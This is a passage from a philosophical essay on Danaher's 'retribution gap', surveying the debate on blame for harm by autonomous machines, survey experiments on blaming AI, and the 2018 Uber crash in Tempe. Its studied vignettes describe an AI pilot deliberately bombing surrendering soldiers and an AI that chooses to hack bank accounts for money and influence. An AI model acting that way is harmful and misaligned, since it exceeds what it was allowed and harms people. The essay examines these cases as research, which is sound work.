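# The retribution gap: John Danaher on blame for harm done by autonomous machines

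## Danaher's argument and where it came from

The retribution gap is a mismatch between people's desire to punish a culpable wrongdoer and the absence of anyone who deserves the punishment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that such gaps will open as robots take over more of what people do. He compared robots with a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian. The driver causes the injury, is to blame for it, and has to pay compensation and go to jail. A robot may well cause an injury too, but it lacks the capacities that would make it blameworthy, and its designers may have too little control over its behaviour to be blamed in its place.

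The comparison relies on three senses of "responsibility". Danaher follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and, more recently, Nicole Vincent, who counts at least six senses. Causal responsibility means having brought an outcome about, whether or not one is to blame for it. Moral or legal responsibility means being a fitting subject of blame for the outcome, which depends on whether the agent has the right mental capacities and exercised them at the time. Liability responsibility means having to compensate the victim, chiefly under civil law, or to face punishment and public condemnation under criminal law.

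Whether a robot raises the problem depends on its autonomous power, Danaher's term, taken from Hellström's work on military drones, for the amount and variety of action a machine can perform without human input. Autonomous power is a matter of degree. A landmine has very little, since it can only explode when something presses on it. A self-driving car has much more, because it brakes, turns and accelerates by itself in many different settings. A remotely piloted drone, however sophisticated, has none, because it is controlled by a person, who can answer for what it does.

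Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it, in proportion to their wrongdoing. Retributive blame marks someone as deserving such punishment. For Danaher, the agent must have intended the harm, been recklessly indifferent to it, or been grossly negligent; ordinary negligence is not enough. This threshold matters because anyone who thinks ordinary negligence deserves some punishment will find more people blameworthy for harm caused by a robot than Danaher does.

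### The debt to Matthias and Sparrow

Danaher traced the idea to a blog post he wrote in late 2014. He admitted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Paper* (2016) that he was "somewhat ignorant of the literature" at the time. In the published paper, he acknowledges two predecessors.

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

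Learning machines upset this division of labour. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has covered, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses that record to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered after landing.

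Matthias supported the example with a survey of programming methods. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. A neural network holds what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. It may go on learning while in service, and its maker then has to permit mistakes because it could not improve without them. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. He thought that society would not give up such machines and therefore faced a responsibility gap that it must deal with in both morals and law.

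Danaher complains that Matthias conflated different kinds of liability and seemed to care more about who will pay than about who deserves blame. This is only partly fair. Matthias said he would treat moral and legal responsibility together, and one of his examples is an executive who loses money because a learning elevator strands him on the 34th floor. But he also defined responsibility partly in terms of resentment and censure, and he noted that one can ask who is morally responsible even where the law makes nobody liable. He did not explain what people do with their resentment when it has no proper object.

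In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) came closer to that by asking whom to try for a war crime if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who were surrendering. Programmers who were not negligent are not to blame, in his view, because a weapon that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems easier to blame, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk of a stray shell, but if the weapon really selects its own targets, the officer does not control the selection. Sparrow also held that punishment requires an offender who can suffer in a way that moves us morally, and he saw no prospect of such a machine in the foreseeable future.

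To this Sparrow added the premise that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that we owe the enemy this much respect, and that nobody could prosecute war crimes otherwise. Autonomous weapons fail this condition, so he concluded that deploying them would be unethical. Philosophers have disputed the premise. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) called Sparrow's argument the most important one against killer robots but rejected it, arguing that responsibility is not the crucial moral question about these weapons.

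Sparrow anticipated Danaher quite closely when he observed that damaging or destroying the guilty machine might appear to satisfy our "psychological need for revenge" and still not count as punishment. Sparrow used the point only to rule out the machine as a candidate for blame, whereas Danaher makes the unsatisfied need his subject.

Danaher states three differences between his argument and Sparrow's. First, he is concerned with everyday uses of robots, not with war or its principles. Second, he claims that what people want from punishment does not match what theories of punishment allow, and he does not object to autonomous robots or their development. Third, he does not say that the gap urgently needs filling, as he thinks Sparrow and Matthias both say of theirs. This more modest argument avoids Simpson and Müller's reply to Sparrow. If a war can be just without someone being responsible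 for each death, Sparrow's conclusion fails, but people injured by robots may still want someone punished.

### Compensation and retribution

Legal writers had mostly worried about compensation for victims. To win an ordinary negligence claim, a victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and many legal tests depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. Danaher, drawing on the legal scholar Ryan Calo, explains how such a claim can fail when a learning machine causes the injury. The manufacturer plainly owes its customers a duty of care, but if it could not have foreseen what the machine did, there may be a compensation gap, in which nobody is legally obliged to pay the victim.

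Lawmakers can close the compensation gap in several ways. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if no one proves that it could have foreseen the harm. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for the acts of another. A social insurance fund can pay the victim. These remedies work because a victim who needs money for hospital bills can accept it from anyone, including someone who did nothing wrong.

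Retributive punishment does not transfer in this way. It is fitting only when the person punished is culpable, and a statute cannot make it true that someone intended a harm or was reckless about it. A legislature could have executives jailed under a strict liability rule, but on the retributivist's view some of them would not deserve it, and the gap between the wish to punish and the presence of a deserving offender would be as wide as before.

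### The six steps

Danaher sets out the argument in numbered steps, which run as follows in paraphrase:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people look to attach retributive blame to that agent or to someone answerable for it, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more and more such harm.
3. So people will look to attach retributive blame to robots, or to those who make and program them.
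4. But neither the robots nor these people will be appropriate subjects of it.
5. If people are looking for someone to blame and nobody is an appropriate subject, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will give rise to a retribution gap.

Step 1 combines a prediction about psychology, for which Danaher cites experiments on how people punish, with a report about philosophy, a pairing he calls an "awkward dance". The report concerns theorists such as Michael Moore, Larry Alexander, Kimberly Ferzan and Antony Duff, who hold that desert should underpin criminal justice. Danaher needs only that this view is influential and that it comes with strict conditions, because the popular desire to punish conflicts with those conditions. He does not argue here that the view is right.

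Step 2 can hold even if robots drive more safely than people, because, as Danaher points out, even a low rate of harm adds up as robots do more. Tatiana Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported the company's figure that its driverless taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 injury crashes over some period, and that machines with this record took over all the driving. Total injury crashes would fall to 18, but those caused by machines would rise from 0 to 18.

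The 18 is a rough figure. Waymo counts every injury crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault, and reports 0.67 per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. That comes to roughly 180 crashes by June 2026, and the cars will have caused only some of them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a smaller reduction, from an independent study covering about 50 million miles; at that rate 32 crashes in 100 would remain. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also warned Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, making firm conclusions difficult. Still, step 2 would fail only if robots caused practically no harm, and Danaher gives reasons not to expect that. People disagree about what moral behaviour requires, moral rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and a machine that learns such rules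 from examples may learn to respond to the wrong feature of its surroundings.

The same numbers raise a problem that Danaher does not discuss. Most bad driving is not drunk driving. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 100 human crashes involve a reckless or grossly negligent driver. By Danaher's threshold, nobody deserves retributive blame for the other 80, even though a human was driving. Replacing the drivers would then cut the number of crashes without a deserving culprit from 80 to 18 at most. Danaher could answer that victims readily blame a careless driver, deserved or not, so their desire for retribution at least has a target. That may be true, but then what is new about the robot case depends more on psychology than the contrast with the drunk driver suggests.

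Danaher devotes most of his philosophical argument to step 4, starting with whether robots can be culpable. A culpable agent must know that its action could do harm, and must intend that harm or be reckless or grossly negligent about it. Danaher doubts that robots can meet these conditions. Critics have long denied that a programmed system could have real beliefs and desires, rather than states we describe that way by analogy. He adds that existing AI works best when it does not copy the human mind. He cites chess computers and face-recognition programs, which extract rules and strategies from huge datasets and need not contain anything that corresponds to an intention. Even a machine with a humanlike mind might not be sensitive to moral reasons.

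He also appeals to the way people treat companies. After the financial crisis of 2008, the public was not satisfied with fines on banks and called for individual bankers to be punished. This evidence about what satisfies people supports the prediction that their anger will pass from the robot to the humans behind it, but it does little to show that the robot doesn't deserve blame.

Some of these remarks have dated. Chess programs were a natural example in 2016, but the best-known AI systems are now language models, which are trained on human writing and can produce long discussions of moral reasons. The claim that successful AI has nothing humanlike about it is harder to make about them, although the older doubt about whether such systems mean or want anything still applies. Danaher also expected that robots would "soon" be driving our cars. By November 2026, Sataua reports, Waymo was providing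 more than half a million rides a week. But remote staff can step in when the cars have trouble, and Reimer calls them "highly automated" rather than autonomous, so on Danaher's scale they may have less autonomous power than their empty driver's seats suggest.

Step 4 concerns the makers. Danaher gives two reasons why they will often escape retributive blame. First, machine learning produces behaviour that programmers did not anticipate, and the problem grows as companies assemble robots from existing packages of code and release them into complicated digital environments. Makers who neither intended the misbehaviour nor were reckless about it fall below the threshold for blame. Second, any blame that remains is divided among the large teams that build sophisticated robots. No member controls the final product, and each person's share may be far too small to match the gravity of a death.

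One could reply that releasing any machine capable of such harm is itself reckless. Danaher rejects this on grounds of fairness: we do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way, and retributivists want people to get what they deserve and no more. (He considers separately a proposal to make a company's managers answerable for its robots, as military commanders are for their troops.)

His answer is convincing for a first, surprising failure and less so for a repeated one. Sataua describes how California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered an active construction closure. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. If a road worker had died in November, though, the company could not have called this type of error unforeseen, even if no engineer could have predicted which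 car would make it or when. Whether it was grossly negligent to keep the service running would then depend on what the company knew and how well it had tried to fix the fault. Danaher allows for such cases, since he says only that blame will be harder to place as autonomous power increases, and that it will sometimes be right to blame a maker or even a robot. The conclusion in step 6 should likewise be that some harms, but not all, will leave a retribution gap.

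Danaher himself raises an objection to step 5. Retributivists want the guilty to suffer what they deserve, so for them something has gone wrong only when a guilty party goes unpunished. In these cases neither the robot nor the engineers are guilty, so a committed retributivist should see no gap, even if the public is angry.

Danaher accepts that this is what matters to a retributivist about desert. He answers that the frustrated desire can itself do damage. People who want a culprit and cannot find one may settle on somebody innocent, which he calls moral scapegoating, and a strict retributivist has more reason than most to object to that. He also expects effects on trust in the law and on the standing of retributivism itself. The answer works, but it makes the gap a problem only if people refuse to accept that nobody is punished for what a robot did, since the lack of punishment is not in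 itself an injustice. How often people will refuse is a question about human behaviour that the six steps do not settle.

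## A weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers: whom people blame

Researchers have asked several hundred people whom they blame for a war crime that Sparrow imagined. In his story, an aircraft flown by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI knows what it is doing and has reasons for it, so Sparrow rules out a targeting error or a confused order. Perhaps guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden, or the AI wants to frighten the enemy troops looking on, or to avenge other robots destroyed in battle. None of these reasons would excuse a human pilot, who would immediately face a war crimes charge.

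Sparrow used the story to argue against deploying such weapons, but he also made a claim about psychology. He wrote that people can easily imagine that a machine caused a death, but "we typically baulk" at the idea that it could be morally responsible. He allowed that some people might not share this intuition. If it is typical, though, most people must direct their anger about the bombing at the officer or the programmers, or at nobody.

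### Why people might look for a culprit

Danaher cites three bodies of research to support his psychological premise that people want wrongdoers punished. One concerns the habit of seeing agency where there is none. The theory is that the brain has a "hyperactive agency detection device" that responds whenever something nearby moves in a way that inertia cannot explain, and some scholars use it to account for belief in spirits. Another concerns the urge to punish. Anthropologists have found punishment in every human society, and people in experiments will punish someone who breaks a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off.

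Danaher relies most on a series of studies by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley on why people punish. Participants matched the penalty to how serious the wrong was and how blameworthy the offender was. They paid more attention to evidence about what the offender deserved, and were unlikely to support an alternative such as restorative justice unless it included some retribution. Some said they favoured deterrence but still punished according to what the offender deserved.

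These last findings fit Danaher's argument less well than he suggests. If people adjust punishment to blameworthiness, they should stop wanting to punish once they accept that nobody was to blame. A retribution gap can therefore last only if people do not accept this, either because they think the machine has a guilty mind or because they suspect that some human was careless. The research on agency detection is more important to Danaher's argument than he allows. He treats it as helpful but inessential, but it gives a reason why people might see guilt in a machine that has none.

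Researchers disagree about whether people are retributivists by nature. Kneer and Christen (2023), in a draft of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, argue that the evidence is mixed, citing the psychologist Fiery Cushman, whose data favour "pro-social" accounts, on which punishment helps people to cooperate. They add that retributivism is a theory of punishment and may not apply to blame. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that a substantial body of evidence supports Danaher on this point, although he criticises the argument on other grounds. The dispute matters for robots because a software update might satisfy people who want to prevent the next bombing, but not people who want a wrongdoer to suffer.

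### Experiments on blame and punishment

Kneer and Christen (2024) set that dispute aside and tested Sparrow's story. They recruited 398 people online in the US, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Everyone read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. For some participants the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and for others it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

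Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility just before moral responsibility to encourage participants to distinguish the two.

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, with an overall effect size of d = 0.89. This statistic, Cohen's d, is the difference between the average ratings of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings vary within a group:

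d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a d of 0.89 means that a random person who read about Woods would give the pilot a higher rating than a random person who read about EMEX2 about 74% of the time. With no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50%.

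Participants were willing to blame the machine, though Sparrow had expected people to baulk at doing so. Its average moral responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. The general gave the same order in both versions, yet participants held him more responsible when he had sent the AI (d = 0.65). In the US and Germany, his rating was clearly above the midpoint only in that version.

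People rated the general as more responsible when he sent an AI than when he sent a human pilot, although Kneer and Christen write that people "partly exculpate" commanders who work with an autonomous system. But they held the general who sent an AI less responsible than a human pilot who drops the bomb himself. Replacing the pilot with an AI therefore removes the human held most responsible, and the general takes on only some of the pilot's share.

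When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for the pilot and the general, the two versions did not differ significantly (the draft gives d = 0.16). Both averages were above the midpoint. If ordinary people agreed with Matthias and Sparrow that nobody is responsible in such a case, they would have rated EMEX2 and the general at the bottom of the scale, but both ratings were far above it. It is less clear that the total stays the same when a machine replaces a pilot. With this many participants, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized difference, but by a rough calculation it would miss a small one (d = 0.2) more often than not.

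Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's hypothesis about the desire for retributive blame "seems to be empirically valid". This conclusion is too strong, because they asked about moral responsibility but not whether anyone should be punished, and they themselves warn that judgments of blame and punishment may differ. They also didn't ask about the people who built EMEX2, who Danaher expects will be the target of much of the anger.

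Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, recruited 3,315 US residents and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read one story about a harmful act in medicine or war, committed by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or alone. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. People do want to punish machines, but they are divided. The average for machines was just below the middle of the scale, and a substantial number of participants chose no punishment at all.

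Before reading the story, participants whose culprit was a machine rated what punishing it would achieve, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. On average, they doubted that punishment would work as retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but they thought that a machine could learn from what it had done wrong (+0.55). Participants with a human culprit did not answer these questions, which may have contributed to the difference between 1.42 and 2.41.

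In Lima and colleagues' study, participants who expected punishment to deter the machine wanted more of it (r = 0.34), as did those who expected it to serve as retribution (r = 0.28). Belief that punishment would reform the machine was not correlated with the wish to punish (r = −0.02), which is evidence against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that people may really want reform. Perhaps people want to express disapproval and do not much mind whether doing so has any effect. Participants also wanted to punish the people and companies around the machine, such as its supervisor and its manufacturer, which supports Danaher's prediction that anger will spread from the robot to its makers.

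The general in Kneer and Christen's study never ordered a war crime, and people might have assigned blame differently if he had. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied who chose the crime. In their basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people in the UK and US rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 on average and the user 45. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking blamed the user more than the AI.

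Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The averages below come from the second experiment and the role swap. Participants rated each party separately, so the two figures need not add up to 100.

| Instruction | Who hacks the accounts | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money | AI | 74 | 50 |
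| Human tells AI to hack accounts | AI | 47 | 87 |
| AI tells human to make money | Human | 26 | 94 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts | Human | 57 | 87 |

People mostly blamed whoever chose the crime, but they blamed humans more than AIs throughout. A human who decided to hack the accounts received a blame score of 94, and an AI that made the same decision received 74. Following instructions reduced blame much more for an AI (to 47) than for a human (to 87). In a further version, the AI also chose the goal, because it wanted money to gain influence over society, but its score barely changed (73).

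The user who asked only for money is the closest match to Kneer and Christen's general. This user did not intend a theft and does not seem to have acted recklessly, but participants gave them about half of the maximum blame. By Danaher's threshold, this blame is misplaced. However, participants may have thought it careless to give an AI such an open-ended order, and they disagreed widely.

Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where the user orders the hacking, the developer had learned from security tests that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where the user only wants money, the developer had not run the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft in both versions. They judged the user less harshly when the story included the developer, but their judgement of the AI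 barely changed. This again suggests that people's anger extends to the makers, although here the makers deserved some of it. Carro and Lagnado did not test the case Danaher's argument is about, in which the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

### Whether blaming the machine closes the gap

If people are willing to blame a machine, there may be no retribution gap. Danaher illustrates this objection with a scene from the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, in which the hotel owner Basil Fawlty shouts at his broken-down car and thrashes it with a branch. People might treat a robot that harms someone the same way, and their desire for retribution would then have a target.

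Danaher accepts that people might blame the robot itself. He cites a study by Kim and Hinds, who found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Another study found that people held robots less responsible the less human they looked. But Danaher argues that makers of cars and military drones have little reason to give their machines a human shape, so the desire for retribution may go unmet in the cases where robots do the most harm.

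The later experiments weaken this reply. A few words about EMEX2's ability to make decisions were enough for participants to blame it, and Lima and colleagues found no notable difference between robots and AI programs without a body. But they found that people doubted whether punishing a machine would work as retribution. Danaher may be right that the desire for retribution will often go unsatisfied, even though he was wrong about the reason.

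His more important reply is that a retributivist should not be content with this solution even where it works. If we punished robots, we would be "tricking ourselves" into thinking we had found a deserving culprit. This describes some people who want to punish machines better than others. Lima and colleagues' participants rated the machines' awareness of their actions at only 0.54 out of 3, against 1.92 for humans, yet many still wanted to punish the machines. Basil Fawlty presumably knew that his car had not broken down on purpose. People who punish a machine knowing that it did not act on purpose hold no false belief about it, but a retributivist still has no reason to approve, because the machine does not deserve punishment.

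Danaher also warns that companies might design robots to attract blame in order to avoid it themselves. The evidence on this is mixed. Kneer and Christen's participants blamed the general more when he sent an AI, and in Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people who strongly blamed the AI blamed the developer too. But Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to a person. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had asked for money fell from 50 to 28. A company might therefore be able to protect its customers, or itself, from blame by changing how it describes its AI.

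All of this assumes that punishing a robot is a mistake, which the philosopher Zac Cogley disputes in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. He argues that a military robot would be useful only if it could tell combatants from civilians, and that it would need to learn from criticism because it would sometimes get this wrong. He uses "machine guilt" to mean an internal state that represents an act as wrong, registers how serious it was, and makes the robot revise its picture of what it may do. The robot would not have to feel anything. Blame is partly meant to tell wrongdoers that they did wrong and get them to acknowledge it, so Cogley concludes that a robot capable of this would deserve blame for what it did within its own field.

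Sparrow would object that such a robot cannot suffer. He thinks we can punish a machine only if we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we later learned that it was innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would gain us nothing morally. Cogley grants that treatment that does not harm the robot is not strictly punishment, so he uses "punishment*" to mean disabling or destroying a robot in order to condemn what it did. He thinks this could still deter, teach and restore trust. If it leaves people dissatisfied because they wanted to see something in pain, he thinks the fault lies in that desire.

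Cogley gives a good reason to respond to a robot's wrongdoing, but he does not show that the response would be retribution. Most of the benefits he lists lie in the future, whereas a retributivist punishes offenders because they deserve it. Destroying a robot cannot teach that robot anything, and Cogley admits that engineers could build one that corrects itself without punishment as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. He also says that the robots he has in mind are a long way off, so Danaher's objection still holds for the machines that exist now.

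Cogley's objection to Danaher's psychological claims is stronger. He describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that the players had lost. Experimenters controlled Robovie from another room, but most players believed it was acting by itself. 65% of the players held it accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. But being annoyed with a robot over a game is very different from wanting it punished for killing someone, and the experiment didn't test whether punishing Robovie would have made the players feel better.

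Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, call for research on this question. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes an AI or a human in its place and the public remains dissatisfied. They do not ask whether the AI deserves punishment, since people will act on how the AI appears to them. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan, whom they cite, argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. If she is right, jailing an engineer might do little for the family of a soldier killed by EMEX2. The calls to punish individual bankers after 2008 suggest otherwise.

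Questionnaires may not settle the matter. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. Danaher cites this kind of costly punishment as evidence of a retributive urge, and here people aimed it at a machine. Researchers would have to watch what people do when they are angry, then ask them later whether deleting the program or punishing its maker had helped.

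Danaher would have reason to worry if deleting the machine satisfied people's desire for retribution. Once the army had scrapped the aircraft, a grieving family might never press anyone to find out whether the general or the manufacturer had been reckless.

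## The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg: whether a human deserves the blame

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was steering itself, but Uber was paying Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if something went wrong. A court later punished Vasquez. If she deserved that punishment, the case was not a pure retribution gap, though other people may have deserved punishment too.

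### What the car and its driver did

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and its rules keep it from assigning blame. Its investigators reconstructed the crash from video and the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software could label a moving object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, or as "other" if it could not classify it. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but switched several times between the other three labels, and each switch erased its record of her earlier positions. Without that record it could not detect that she was crossing the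 road, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It gave the driver no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely; otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

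A rough calculation suggests how much the delay mattered. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from her. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Brakes don't take effect instantly, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because both companies thought the two systems would interfere. Volvo later simulated its braking system on 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

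Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's route, but its log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said instead that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

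The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. The company had done too little about "automation complacency", the tendency of people who supervise a machine to stop paying attention. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, less than five months before the crash. Two other factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

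### What the prosecutors decided

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. In a short letter to her Maricopa counterpart, that county's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She did not discuss whether any manager or engineer had committed a crime, but she asked for an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), so there seems to have been no compensation gap.

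Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for any economic loss. NHPR reports that at the hearing the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

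Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which Arizona defines as recklessly exposing someone else to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. She therefore admitted to recklessness, which is enough for retributive blame on Danaher's account. But defendants accept plea deals for many reasons, so the plea alone is weak evidence of her state of mind. The video is better evidence, because it shows her looking away for a third of the journey. Anyone who did that in an ordinary car would be at fault, and Vasquez knew that she was in a prototype.

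Her punishment was therefore not moral scapegoating, at least if her recklessness deserved three years' probation. It is less clear whether she should have been the only person charged. Little of what went wrong here came from a learning machine doing something its programmers never expected, which is the usual reason for holding a maker innocent. People at Uber chose the one-second delay and decided to send drivers out alone. If a manager knew that lone drivers were looking at their phones and did nothing, that manager may have deserved punishment and escaped it. That would be a failure to prosecute, not a retribution gap. But if several people each made a modest mistake, none of them may have been grossly negligent, even though together they ran a dangerous test. In that case, anyone who wanted Uber's staff punished for Herzberg's death would face a retribution gap.

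### Which human is most responsible

Eight months before the crash, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) argued in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that worries about such gaps are mostly unjustified. He accepts that a self-driving car is a limited kind of agent, since it pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But people give it the goal, supervise it and can stop or update it. It is not a responsible agent, because it cannot defend what it did or respond to criticism.

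Nyholm compares the car to a small child whose parent tells it to rake leaves and then supervises. The child does most of the work, but the two are acting together, with the parent in charge. If an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, we hold the adult responsible even if the child carries the gun. Nyholm thinks people who use robots are in the adult's position. He also denies that unpredictability excuses them. In his view, someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine run by a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, precisely because they knew they could not predict it.

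On this view, the important question is which human is most responsible. Nyholm suggests five questions for identifying that person. The answers below are based on the facts from Tempe.

| Nyholm's question | Answer in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Who is supervising and controlling the car? | Vasquez on the road; Uber was meant to supervise her |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | Vasquez at any moment; Uber could halt the testing |
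| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | Uber's, including its limits on braking |
| Who is better placed to observe how it behaves on the road? | Vasquez at the time; Uber afterwards, from its recordings |
| Who understands how it works, at least in outline? | Uber's engineers in detail; Vasquez from three weeks' training |

The questions identify the right parties and explain why it seems natural to blame Vasquez for the last six seconds and Uber for the conditions she was working in. They don't provide a way to weigh one against the other, and Nyholm does not claim that they do.

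A more serious problem is that the person most responsible for a harm may not be responsible enough to deserve retributive blame. Suppose Vasquez had watched carefully and braked as soon as she could, and Uber had taken every sensible precaution. Someone would still count as most responsible on Nyholm's questions, but nobody would deserve to be punished. Nyholm could therefore help us find a responsible human in more cases and still leave many of Danaher's gaps open.

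Roos de Jong, of the Rathenau Instituut in the Netherlands, raised a different objection in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019). She argues that the five questions can point to different people, who may not be working together. She uses one of Nyholm's own examples against him. The owner of a car tells it to drive to the grocery store, and the company that made it determines the route. The car crashes halfway there, only because of where it was at that moment. The owner and the company each collaborate with the car but not with each other, so it is hard to see how they could be jointly responsible.

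The example is a weaker argument for a gap in blame than it looks. Nobody in it deserves punishment, because going shopping and choosing a normal route aren't wrong. The objection works better when both parties are slightly careless, for instance when an owner puts off a software update and the company sends out a confusing warning about it. De Jong adds that several firms may have written the software, which makes it even harder to trace a crash to particular people. The Tempe crash was simpler because Vasquez worked for the company that built the system, but the investigation still did not settle how much blame each side deserved.

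### Robots as instruments

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler agrees with Nyholm that humans are usually responsible, but not that they collaborate with their machines. According to Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, people who act together need a shared intention. He tests the idea against an account by the philosopher Michael Bratman, which he thinks is the one most favourable to Nyholm. For Anna and Ben to go for a walk together in Bratman's sense, three things must be true:

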